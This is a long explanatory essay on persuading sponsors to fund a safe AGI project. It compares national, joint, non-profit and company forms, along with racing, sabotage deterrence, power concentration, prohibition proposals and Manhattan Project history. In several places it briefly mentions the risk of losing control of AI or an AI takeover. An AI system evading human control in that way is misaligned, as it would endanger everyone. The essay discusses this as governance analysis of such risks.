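# Persuading governments, companies and donors to build safe AGI

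## What a safe AGI project is and why it needs a sponsor

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. A safe AGI project is an organised effort to develop AGI under a mandate that ranks safety above speed, profit and national advantage. It needs a sponsor, which is a government, company or donor that pays for the project and can change or end it. People who expect AGI to be dangerous have proposed such projects for more than a decade, and for most of that time private companies have done the work.

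### Terms

Definitions of AGI vary widely, so a sponsor who agrees to support "AGI" may have a much weaker system in mind than the person asking. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires only that an AI match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill requires that the system do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts at any level.

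Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs. Since September 2026 the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so a US official who uses the term may mean an ordinary chatbot.

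A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend.

Safety covers more than alignment. In the treaty that MacAskill drafts for Forethought, "safe" models have been tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of them, and they cannot help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan such as building a new bioweapon. The draft also requires the models to be secure, so that even a state's hackers cannot steal them and nobody can realistically alter them into unsafe ones. It gives no figure for acceptable risk, and a real project would have to set one before its first large training run.

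### How it differs from a grant, a regulation or a ban

A safety research grant pays people to study AI safety while others build frontier models. These grants are usually small. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that the UK's AI Security Institute offered seed grants of up to £200,000 each for safeguarding societal systems, from a total of at most £4 million. By comparison, private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024.

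Regulation also leaves companies to build AGI, but sets conditions on how they do it. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* lists examples from 2026, including a bipartisan US bill on shutting down dangerous systems and a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to place independent evaluators inside the laboratories. A ban forbids building AGI, either temporarily or permanently.

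A safe AGI project builds AGI but changes who decides when to train the next model and whether to stop. Such a project can be combined with a ban. Under MacAskill's treaty, for example, member states would forbid frontier training outside the project.

### Four forms

The most familiar form of AGI project is a national crash programme, in which one state gives the work money and priority on a wartime scale, as the United States did to build the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted such a programme in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected scientists, executives and officials to agree that superintelligence was close, much as physicists had come to agree about the bomb before the US government acted.

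Calling an AI project a "Manhattan Project" does not mean that it aims at safety. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, observed that people use the name both for advancing AI and for keeping it within guardrails. Rendall and colleagues recount that in the same year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This would be a crash programme without a safety mandate, so it falls outside the definition used here.

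In a joint project, several governments pay for and oversee a single effort. MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran early communications satellites. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield prefers a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies. In a survey of the field, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also lists a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory.

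A publicly funded non-profit laboratory is a more modest request. The main example is LawZero, which was founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and has won public money. Bengio says it aims to build "Scientist AI", a system that is safe by design and can also act as a guardrail.

The last form is a company founded for safety, which takes investors' money but writes a public purpose into its charter. Anthropic is an example. OpenAI has moved between forms. It began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations, and OpenAI says its leaders later concluded that AGI would take far more resources than they had imagined.

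### Why anyone needs persuading

Economists call something a public good when everyone benefits from it, including those who paid nothing. Protection from dangerous AGI fits this definition, because a project that keeps AGI under control makes people in every country safer, while only its sponsor pays. Bengio and colleagues find the same pattern in AI today. Developers bear only part of the risks they create, and the benefits of making society more resilient to AI are spread so widely that each party has reason to underinvest. A government can tax its own citizens to pay for a public good, but it can't tax the people in other countries who also benefit. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) therefore wants states to manage the technology as a global public good.

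Competition is probably a bigger obstacle to funding safe AGI than the benefit to foreigners who don't pay for it. A large country that expected a catastrophe would pay for a laboratory even if nobody else did, because its own share of the protection would be worth many times the price. But a careful AGI project may protect nobody if a careless one finishes first.

This is why MacAskill puts a monopoly, at least a short one, near the top of his requirements. It would let the developer slow down at dangerous moments, and he thinks even a few months' pause at a time could be hugely valuable. Without a monopoly or something like it, rivals have a reason to drop precautions one after another, which the literature calls a race to the bottom. Bengio, quoted in Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*, warned business leaders that without government guardrails, competition favours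 people with fewer ethics. Some AI company employees appear to agree. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in 2026 that more than a thousand of them had asked the US government to help them pace progress.

The advocate asks a sponsor to pay for the project and to accept the risk that another project will build AGI first. Knowing the danger does not guarantee that a sponsor will agree to either. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio grants that many decision-makers now know AI might be catastrophic, but he questions how willing they are to take unconventional steps.

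### Five beliefs and a calculation

To start such a project and keep it safe, a sponsor has to hold five beliefs together:

1. AGI may come soon.
2. It is dangerous by default, meaning that harm is likely unless someone does special work to prevent it.
3. A project could make it safer.
4. This sponsor should act.
5. Safety should outrank speed.

Informed people dispute every one of them. On timing, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived. On danger, Bengio (2024), in *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, cites survey respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That is alarming, but someone could accept it and still think the danger unlikely. On whether a project would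 help, Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, reports that Schmidt and two co-authors warned that a Manhattan Project for AI could backfire. A minister who accepts that AGI is coming soon, that it is dangerous and that a project would help can still say that the job belongs to Washington or to the companies. The US commission of 2024 did want its own country to act, but by racing to build AGI.

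*Illustrative calculation, with invented figures.* Suppose that a legislature has 100 members and that 70 of them agree with each belief. Suppose also that the beliefs are independent, so that a member's view on one gives no clue to the same member's view on another. Then:

| Members who believe that... | Number |
|---|---|
| AGI may come soon | 70 |
| ...and it is dangerous by default | 49 |
| ...and a project could make it safer | 34 |
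| ...and their country should act | 24 |
| ...and safety should outrank speed | 17 |

Every belief has a comfortable majority, and the project has 17 votes (0.7 multiplied by itself five times is about 0.17).

Real beliefs are not independent, so the true number of supporters could be far above or below 17. If the same 70 members hold all five beliefs, all 70 support the project. Support could also be zero, because 30 members reject each belief, and those 150 rejections are enough for each of the 100 members to reject at least one.

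Some of the links help the advocate. MacAskill compares a US political elite that sees AI as roughly comparable to electricity with one that takes seriously an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. He thinks the first situation is more likely, but the second group would accept much larger sacrifices, so an advocate who wins the argument about timing will find it easier to win the argument about action. Other links hurt the advocate. A politician convinced that AGI is near and decisive has a new reason to fear a rival's lead, and may want speed above all. One convinced that AGI is extremely dangerous may doubt that any project could make it safe, and prefer a ban.

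*Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises a *New Yorker* investigation of the head of OpenAI. According to that account, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. The officials looked into the claim and found no evidence for it. Altman stressed national competition to government audiences, but danger and international coordination to people worried about safety. Whatever his motives were, a sponsor persuaded by the threat of a foreign race has little reason to let the project slow down. An advocate has to find out which belief a sponsor lacks, then check that arguing for it does not weaken another belief the sponsor needs.

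### Where the idea came from

Altman had used the comparison before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 email, he asked Elon Musk whether it would be good to start "a Manhattan Project for AI", structured as a non-profit so that the technology would belong to the world. He thought humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to develop it first.

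The best-known call for a government to do it came in May 2023, when the economist Samuel Hammond published an essay in *Politico*. He expanded on it a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Hammond gave the project five functions:

- to bring the heads of the leading AI companies together, so that they disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols;
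- to build government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks;
- to compel the companies to collaborate on alignment research, and to train and test risky models in those secure facilities;
- to let outside scientists study the insides of large models;
- to give the government a platform for training models of its own.

He sorted research into three tiers, modelled on biological laboratories. Companies could freely continue low-risk work, which covered nearly all existing products. Companies working on models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. The largest training runs could happen only in the government's data centres.

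Hammond offered his plan as an alternative to both a pause and what he called reactive regulation. He pointed out that the original Manhattan Project had tried to master atomic weapons, not slow them down. He wanted the state to train models far beyond what any company could then justify commercially, including models it had reason to think dangerous, because that would reveal their abilities years early. He admitted that this might produce a superintelligence by accident, but preferred to take that risk under controlled conditions. Readers who think the danger is greater will find this the weakest step, since it relies on the containment working the first time.

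His cost estimate is badly out of date. He compared an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4 with the Manhattan Project's total cost of $24 billion in current dollars, and concluded that several billion would give the government a clear lead. OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project has since drawn pledges of $500 billion over four years, about twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

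Later that month a University of Chicago sociologist proposed in Salon an international "San Francisco Project". It could be a single isolated facility, a set of large grants, or prizes of up to a billion dollars for solving alignment. The grants or prizes would not make it a safe AGI project as defined here, because nobody involved would have to build AGI. The essay insisted that unless such a project stays focused on safety, it will add to the efforts advancing AI capabilities, a problem every later design has had to face.

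In December 2026 private companies build the frontier models. The strongest public ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the best models with freely downloadable weights come from China and are some months behind. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) said this private development had very little government oversight. The columnist Peggy Noonan made the same complaint in October 2026, in a piece that Mint reprinted as *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*. She wrote that the US government started and oversaw the bomb, whereas private firms started, funded and carried out the pursuit of AI. Altman himself said in early 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project but, according to SoylentNews, added that this did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory". A government that wanted such a project now would probably need these companies'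 staff and chips. MacAskill's plan assumes this, and under it the government would hire one or more of the companies to do the work.

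## Deciding whether to ask for a project at all

Someone who believes that AGI is dangerous could argue for a government project to build it, stricter rules for the companies building it now, or a treaty that stops everyone from building it. An advocate has to choose among these before approaching a sponsor, because a government may agree to a project and then build a more dangerous one than the advocate had in mind.

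### The case for a project

A government that merges rival AGI projects removes much of their reason to cut corners on safety to compete with each other. According to *Should there be just one western AGI project*, this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside a single project can still race each other and regulation might have slowed the separate projects anyway. The merged project would also still have foreign competitors.

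A leading AGI developer with fewer competitors can pause, but only for as long as its lead lasts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A project that merged the American laboratories and did nothing else would therefore have about six months to spend on safety.

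In his note for Forethought, MacAskill would lengthen the lead by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which he says he would gladly accept in return for the ability to stop and start. He expects far more safety research to happen once AI systems can do it themselves, so he values a month's pause at that point more than a month's delay now.

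A pause achieves little if someone steals the model weights and continues development. A government can use its own security services to protect the weights, and one developer's weights are easier to guard than several developers' weights.

The last argument for a state or joint project is about who would control superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect that on the present course a private company will build it, perhaps in partnership with government agencies, and that between one and ten people will control it. In a state project, elected officials, legislators and courts could at least intervene. In a joint project, other governments could intervene too.

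### How a joint project compares with the alternatives

MacAskill compares a joint project, run by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, with three other arrangements.

| Alternative | Where a joint project is better | Where it is worse |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US alone | It limits the power of any one country, and so the risk of a dictatorship that relies on AI. It is more legitimate and more likely to share benefits formally. Pooled resources may give it a larger lead, with more room to pause and less pressure to develop dangerous military uses. | It is more bureaucratic, so it could fall behind, or make incompetent decisions that end in an AI takeover. More parties have to keep its secrets. |
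| Private companies under regulation | It is more likely to have a monopoly, which reduces racing and leaves more time to deal with misalignment. Government involvement may improve security. | It is more centralised, which could lead to abuse of power and less innovation. |
| A project led by the UN | It is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and is less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council. | It is less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict. |

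The advantages of an international project are mostly that it spreads power more widely than a US-only project and allows more time for alignment work than private companies would. An advocate who worries only about alignment could therefore be content with a US project, while one who worries only about dictatorship might do better with several regulated companies. MacAskill worries about both, and thinks most of the benefit comes from combining a monopoly on developing AGI with limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship.

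He tentatively concludes that a joint project is the best feasible option. His main doubts are that nobody has governed anything quite like this before, that a bureaucracy may decide badly, and that power may end up more concentrated than it would with well-regulated companies. He has become more hesitant since writing the note. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that AI improving its own software will have a fairly muted effect and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly.

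His comparison does not include a general ban on AGI. He also compares arrangements that work roughly as their designers intend, while the main objections concern what happens when rivals and sponsors pursue their own aims.

### Whether a project would start a race

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence imply that racing would be extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival.

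If superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would have reason to attack an American project before it finished. Secrecy would not solve this, because rivals will keep pace if their spies can get into the project and may use force if they can't. A decisive advantage would probably require a very rapid jump in ability, because gradual improvement would give other countries time to match it or intervene. But a rapid jump leaves developers the least time to work out how to control the system. Even if the United States avoided an attack and kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have the same decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country.

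Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, objected more bluntly, calling an AGI race "a suicide race". Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. He argued that nobody knows how to control a system better than people at AI research, and that competitors would have no opportunity to learn how. He wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, science, education, healthcare and defence.

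A government could believe all this and still race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A state that cares about survival will go ahead. An agreement would change the decision only if it lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

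They describe the choice between racing and restraint with the following payoffs, shown here for one of the two states:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Each state does best by doing what the other does, whether that is racing or holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so states break their promises to hold back.

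The payoffs also determine how much a state must trust its rival before it should hold back. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, so a state that gave its rival a 12% chance of restraint should hold back itself. That threshold seems far too low. It comes from setting the payoff for holding back alone at 0, and a state that fears subjugation would give that outcome a much lower payoff. At −100, the state would have to be about 93% sure that its rival would hold back.

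The payoff of 2 also matters. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they think even the winner of a race faces war, loss of control and the end of its democracy. Someone who thinks a lone American victory would be the best outcome would replace it with a number above 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

So their case for restraint needs inspectors who can provide about 93% confidence. They are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and stand apart from the rest of the economy. That separation is doubtful now that companies build the frontier models and sell access to them. Scher and colleagues, who also want inspection, think inspectors would initially need continuing physical access to the chips to tell whether their owners were training new models or running existing ones.

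An advocate of a joint project can reply that these criticisms apply mainly to a national race, and that China would have less to fear from a project it joined or could at least inspect. MacAskill would encourage China to join, and would give countries that stop frontier training a share of the proceeds whether they join or not. But he assumes the United States would refuse to include China among the founders, who are all American allies or partners. China might see little difference between such a project and an American one.

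Advocates also say that the race has already begun, so a project can hardly start it. Rendall and colleagues disagree, arguing that China, at least in public, does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that they see only Washington promoting the idea of such a race. If they are right, a US crash programme could start the race that its supporters use to justify it.

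### Whether rivals would sabotage it

Schmidt's warning that a Manhattan Project for AI could backfire comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. According to the summary in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into an insurmountable geopolitical advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

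A state would have reason to sabotage a rival's AI project whether or not the rival could control its AI, since an uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone and a controlled one could let the rival dominate everyone else. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and model poisoning to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The threat of sabotage alone might be enough to make states restrain their own AI projects.

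Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the paper in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published by RAND, an American research institute that advises the government. Mazarr repeats their main criticisms in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The three argue that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious point at which to attack. They warn that each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia and might start a war by mistake.

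Other critics focus on the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists that clear red line among the reasons nuclear deterrence works. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, argues that progress towards superintelligence is much harder to see from outside.

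These are good reasons to doubt that sabotage would keep the peace, but weaker reasons to think that nobody would try it. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, but they think war is more likely if the rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself.

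A crash programme would also be easier to attack than the industry it replaced. The RAND critics doubted that sabotage would work partly because cloud computing spreads AI across many sites. A government that gathers the best chips and researchers into a few secure facilities gives up some of that protection. A joint project could spread its data centres across several countries, and fewer governments would have a motive to attack it. MacAskill lists the threat of cyberattacks or strikes against a solo American project as one pressure that might bring the United States into a joint one.

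Mazarr, by contrast, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, with no moment when one country can seize control of the world. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and he wants the United States to keep up in AI development and make its society harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience and want to avoid disrupting American progress. Neither plan requires a government to build AGI, but they would protect people less if a developer lost control of a system that no country could withstand.

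### Whether it would concentrate power

A project that kept AGI under control could still put a small group permanently in charge. Katzke and Futerman think the people running a successful American project would find a coup far easier than anyone would today. Democratic oversight would then depend on their goodwill. A race increases this risk because the project has to work quickly and in secret, and legislators have little time to design safeguards.

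MacAskill proposes involving several democracies. Each would insist on checks because it would fear the others, and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. This reasoning seems right but incomplete, because in his design the United States holds 52% of the votes and can decide most questions alone. He accepts this because he thinks the United States would refuse anything less.

The other reply is that private development concentrates power too. If the estimate of one to ten people is roughly right, a company's leaders would face fewer formal constraints than a president does. But a company has no army, and its competitors can expose or outbid it. A government that merges the companies removes those competitors, so the advocate should be able to say which courts, legislators or foreign governments will check the project's power instead.

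### Asking for inspection or prohibition instead

Some campaigners for international limits on AI regard a "CERN for AI" as a distraction. They argue that merging all the leading companies under a pause might improve safety but is politically unrealistic, and that governments are much more likely to fund a new laboratory that stays two or three generations behind the companies and changes little. They think the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. They want governments to agree on red lines first, then set up an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

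This argument is persuasive against a catch-up laboratory, since ministers who have paid for one may feel that they have dealt with the problem. It is weaker against a joint project whose members forbid frontier training elsewhere, because such a project would need the same inspectors, and the diplomats who negotiated it would have to settle many of the same questions.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want prohibition. They reject a joint project because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that includes any international body that tried. Under their proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would:

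- ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations;
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations;
- allow more than 16 top-end chips, or the equivalent, only in monitored facilities (16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025);
- forbid research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine the monitoring.

The research ban is the most controversial part, and they say they dislike it too. They include it because better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone.

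They acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They also admit that the political will does not yet exist.

This plan differs from MacAskill's mainly in when to stop. He would hurry to build systems that can do safety research, then pause and use them. Scher and colleagues would stop before anyone trains such systems, because early AGI might be neither trustworthy nor controllable, and they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. MacAskill's pause would come too late if they are right, but if he is right, stopping earlier would leave the world without its best tool for solving the problem, possibly for decades.

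A project could still follow the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the halt, including a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution. Someone who wants a ban now might reasonably help design a project for later.

### When a sponsor wants the power and ignores the danger

Advocates tell governments that AGI would be extremely powerful and extremely dangerous, but officials may believe only the first claim. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission came close to this position in November 2024, when it recommended racing to AGI without a safety mandate. Tegmark complained that its report treated AGI as almost certainly controllable and that the commission seemed to have consulted few AI experts.

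The month after the recommendation, Katzke and Futerman wrote that it had not yet had a significant influence, and that most American politicians still wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. In March 2025, Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* reported that policymakers in Congress were considering the idea. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had just called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project". No state programme has since taken over AGI development from the companies.

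Describing AI development as a race has been more persuasive. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and find that his administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Companies also talk about a race. According to Semafor, OpenAI warned the administration in a 2025 letter that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. Still, the US government has not always acted as if it were in a race, since it has let Nvidia sell some of its advanced chips to China under certain conditions.

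The commission is imperfect evidence about what happens when safety advocates make a request, because its subject is China and it was probably always going to think in terms of competition. But an advocate who persuades a government will end up working with people like the commission's members, many of whom will have heard the argument about power first.

### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

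A dispute in 2026 gives some idea of how a state behaves when an AI supplier tries to set limits. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* describes it from a libertarian perspective, with sympathy for the company. Anthropic refused to sign a contract with the Department of Defense unless the department promised not to use Anthropic's technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The department responded by labelling the company a "supply chain threat", which would have forced major companies, including Amazon, Google and Nvidia, to cut business ties with it.

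The Pentagon described the dispute as being about who decides how the country fights. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, said that the department had come to depend on a single provider that wanted "to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". Anthropic described a narrower issue, with Amodei saying that current AI systems cannot exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day. He allowed that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

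Anthropic sued, and a federal judge ruled in its favour, calling the department's actions "Orwellian" and illegal retaliation for protected speech. By the spring of 2026 the administration seemed to be backing down, although the two sides were still in court and in private talks. One cause, Reason suggests, was Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which was so good at exploiting security holes that the government wanted the company's help against cyberattacks.

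Meanwhile OpenAI signed its own contract. Altman had said he shared Anthropic's red lines, and he gave assurances that the bans on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons remained. But Reason reports that the contract lets the Pentagon use the technology for "all lawful purposes" and rules out the disputed uses only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon could loosen that restriction by changing its own policy.

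The dispute was about surveillance and weapons rather than halting AGI development, but it suggests how a defence ministry might treat a project director who refused to continue. Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers, a court to appeal to and a product the government needed. The director of a state laboratory would probably have none of these.

Advocates of a state project may also find the Pentagon's position hard to dismiss. They argue that elected governments, not a few executives, should control AGI, and Michael was making much the same argument about weapons. If the public's representatives have the final say, they can remove a safety limit as well as impose one. An advocate who wants the limit to last therefore needs a law or treaty that the sponsor cannot change alone.

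### When each argument holds

The case for a project is good if someone will build AGI soon regardless, and if a pause of months or a few years would make it much safer. The project also needs a lead longer than the pause, or an agreement with whoever is close behind. A national monopoly with a six-month lead helps little if alignment takes ten years.

Asking for a prohibition is better if alignment may take decades and the United States and China come to fear superintelligence enough to accept inspectors. The prohibition also has to come early, before better algorithms make dangerous training runs too small to find. Leaving development to regulated companies looks best if progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, and if customers' demand for reliable products leads companies to solve most of the alignment problem.

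Katzke and Futerman's warning applies most strongly to a national project whose rivals cannot check what it is doing and believe that superintelligence would be decisive. It applies much less to a project that those rivals have joined. The threat of sabotage follows the same pattern, except that it also grows as the project gets closer to success.

The advocate also has to estimate what a particular sponsor would do with the request. Suppose asking is twice as likely to produce a crash programme without a safety mandate as it is to produce a safe AGI project. Then it is worth asking only if the safe project would reduce the danger by more than twice as much as the crash programme would increase it. One way to find out is to ask officials, before proposing anything, whether they would let a project stop for six months while a rival was six months behind. If not, the advocate should expect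 a crash programme and would do better to ask for inspection or regulation.

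## Learning from how earlier state projects won approval

Advocates asking for a safe AGI project can learn from what persuaded governments to fund earlier projects that were expensive and might have failed. The most useful cases are the atomic bomb, the European physics laboratory CERN, an American AI programme of the 1980s, and an American particle accelerator that Congress cancelled during construction. The 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy are also useful, because they were proposals for governments to hold back.

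### The Manhattan Project

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because of its military uses. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. He helped Albert Einstein draft a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed in August 1939. Einstein wrote that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible. He believed the German government was supporting the research, and wrote that the American government should do the same.

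Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, took the letter to the White House on 11 October. According to the official history, Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), Roosevelt worried about finding the money, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning. Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium. Its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000 for materials.

Little happened for more than a year, partly because the scientists could not tell officials whether a bomb would work. In 1939 Enrico Fermi, who ran the main experiments with Szilard, saw "little likelihood" of one. In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's war research, wanted to know whether uranium would matter in the coming war, so he asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the programme. Its reviewers reported in May that a bomb was possible eventually, but certainly not before 1945.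 In July a second group could not promise any immediate applications.

A British committee code-named MAUD gave him one that same month. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would produce an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* says the committee's report was influential because its plans were specific and Bush and Roosevelt thought highly of its scientists.

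Even so, it nearly went unread. Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the head of the American uranium committee filed his copy without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and both men lobbied in Washington. Gosling leaves Oliphant out and describes Bush acting on a draft as soon as it arrived. Both accounts could be true, since Bush's copy came through a separate office in London.

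James Conant, Bush's deputy, had wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war. But in September 1941, after physicists had shown him plans for a definite weapon, he said, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first," according to Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014).

Roosevelt approved the project in stages. On 9 October 1941 he let Bush find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* notes that he reserved the decision on production for himself. In November a third American review confirmed the main British findings and estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million. Roosevelt returned the report in January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, with a handwritten "OK" and the advice to keep it in a safe. That September the project got a strong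 manager, General Leslie Groves, and top priority for supplies. Roosevelt gave the last approval on 28 December 1942, which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls inevitable after the earlier decisions.

Ord puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project by August 1945 at $1.83 billion, of which the government spent only $15 million in the first three years. The MAUD committee had expected a uranium plant to cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times as much. It is hard to know whether Roosevelt would have agreed to the true cost in 1941. By the time that cost was clear, the country was at war, and the whole project cost as much as nine days of military spending.

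### After Germany stopped being a threat

German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt a full bomb programme. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's work was making no progress. Groves replied that he could not rely on this while any evidence pointed the other way. In June 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States *had been* in a serious race with Germany. That month, the Manhattan Project reached its peak of about 125,000 workers. By Ord's figures, the project spent just over half of its money in 1944, when the original reason for it was disappearing.

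That November, investigators following the Allied armies found that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined the project only because he feared a German bomb. By his own account, reproduced in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he resigned as soon as he learned the Germans had given up on building one. Few other scientists left for that reason, and his superiors did not let him discuss his decision with colleagues. According to IEER's *Always the target*, officials had apparently ruled out Germany as the first target as early as May 1943, without telling the scientists.

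By 1945 the project had other justifications, including ending the war with Japan and impressing the Soviet Union. Another was the two billion dollars already spent. Ord quotes Szilard recalling that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, said Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had been offered clear terms of surrender, but the petition went through Byrnes and never reached Truman.

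Einstein came to see signing the letter as his biggest regret, according to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* gives some reason to doubt that refusing would have helped, because without the Manhattan Project several countries would probably have built the bomb some years later, at about the same time. But the project continued after the threat that justified it had ended. An advocate who wins approval for an AGI project by pointing to a rival should not expect the project to stop if the rival drops out.

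### CERN

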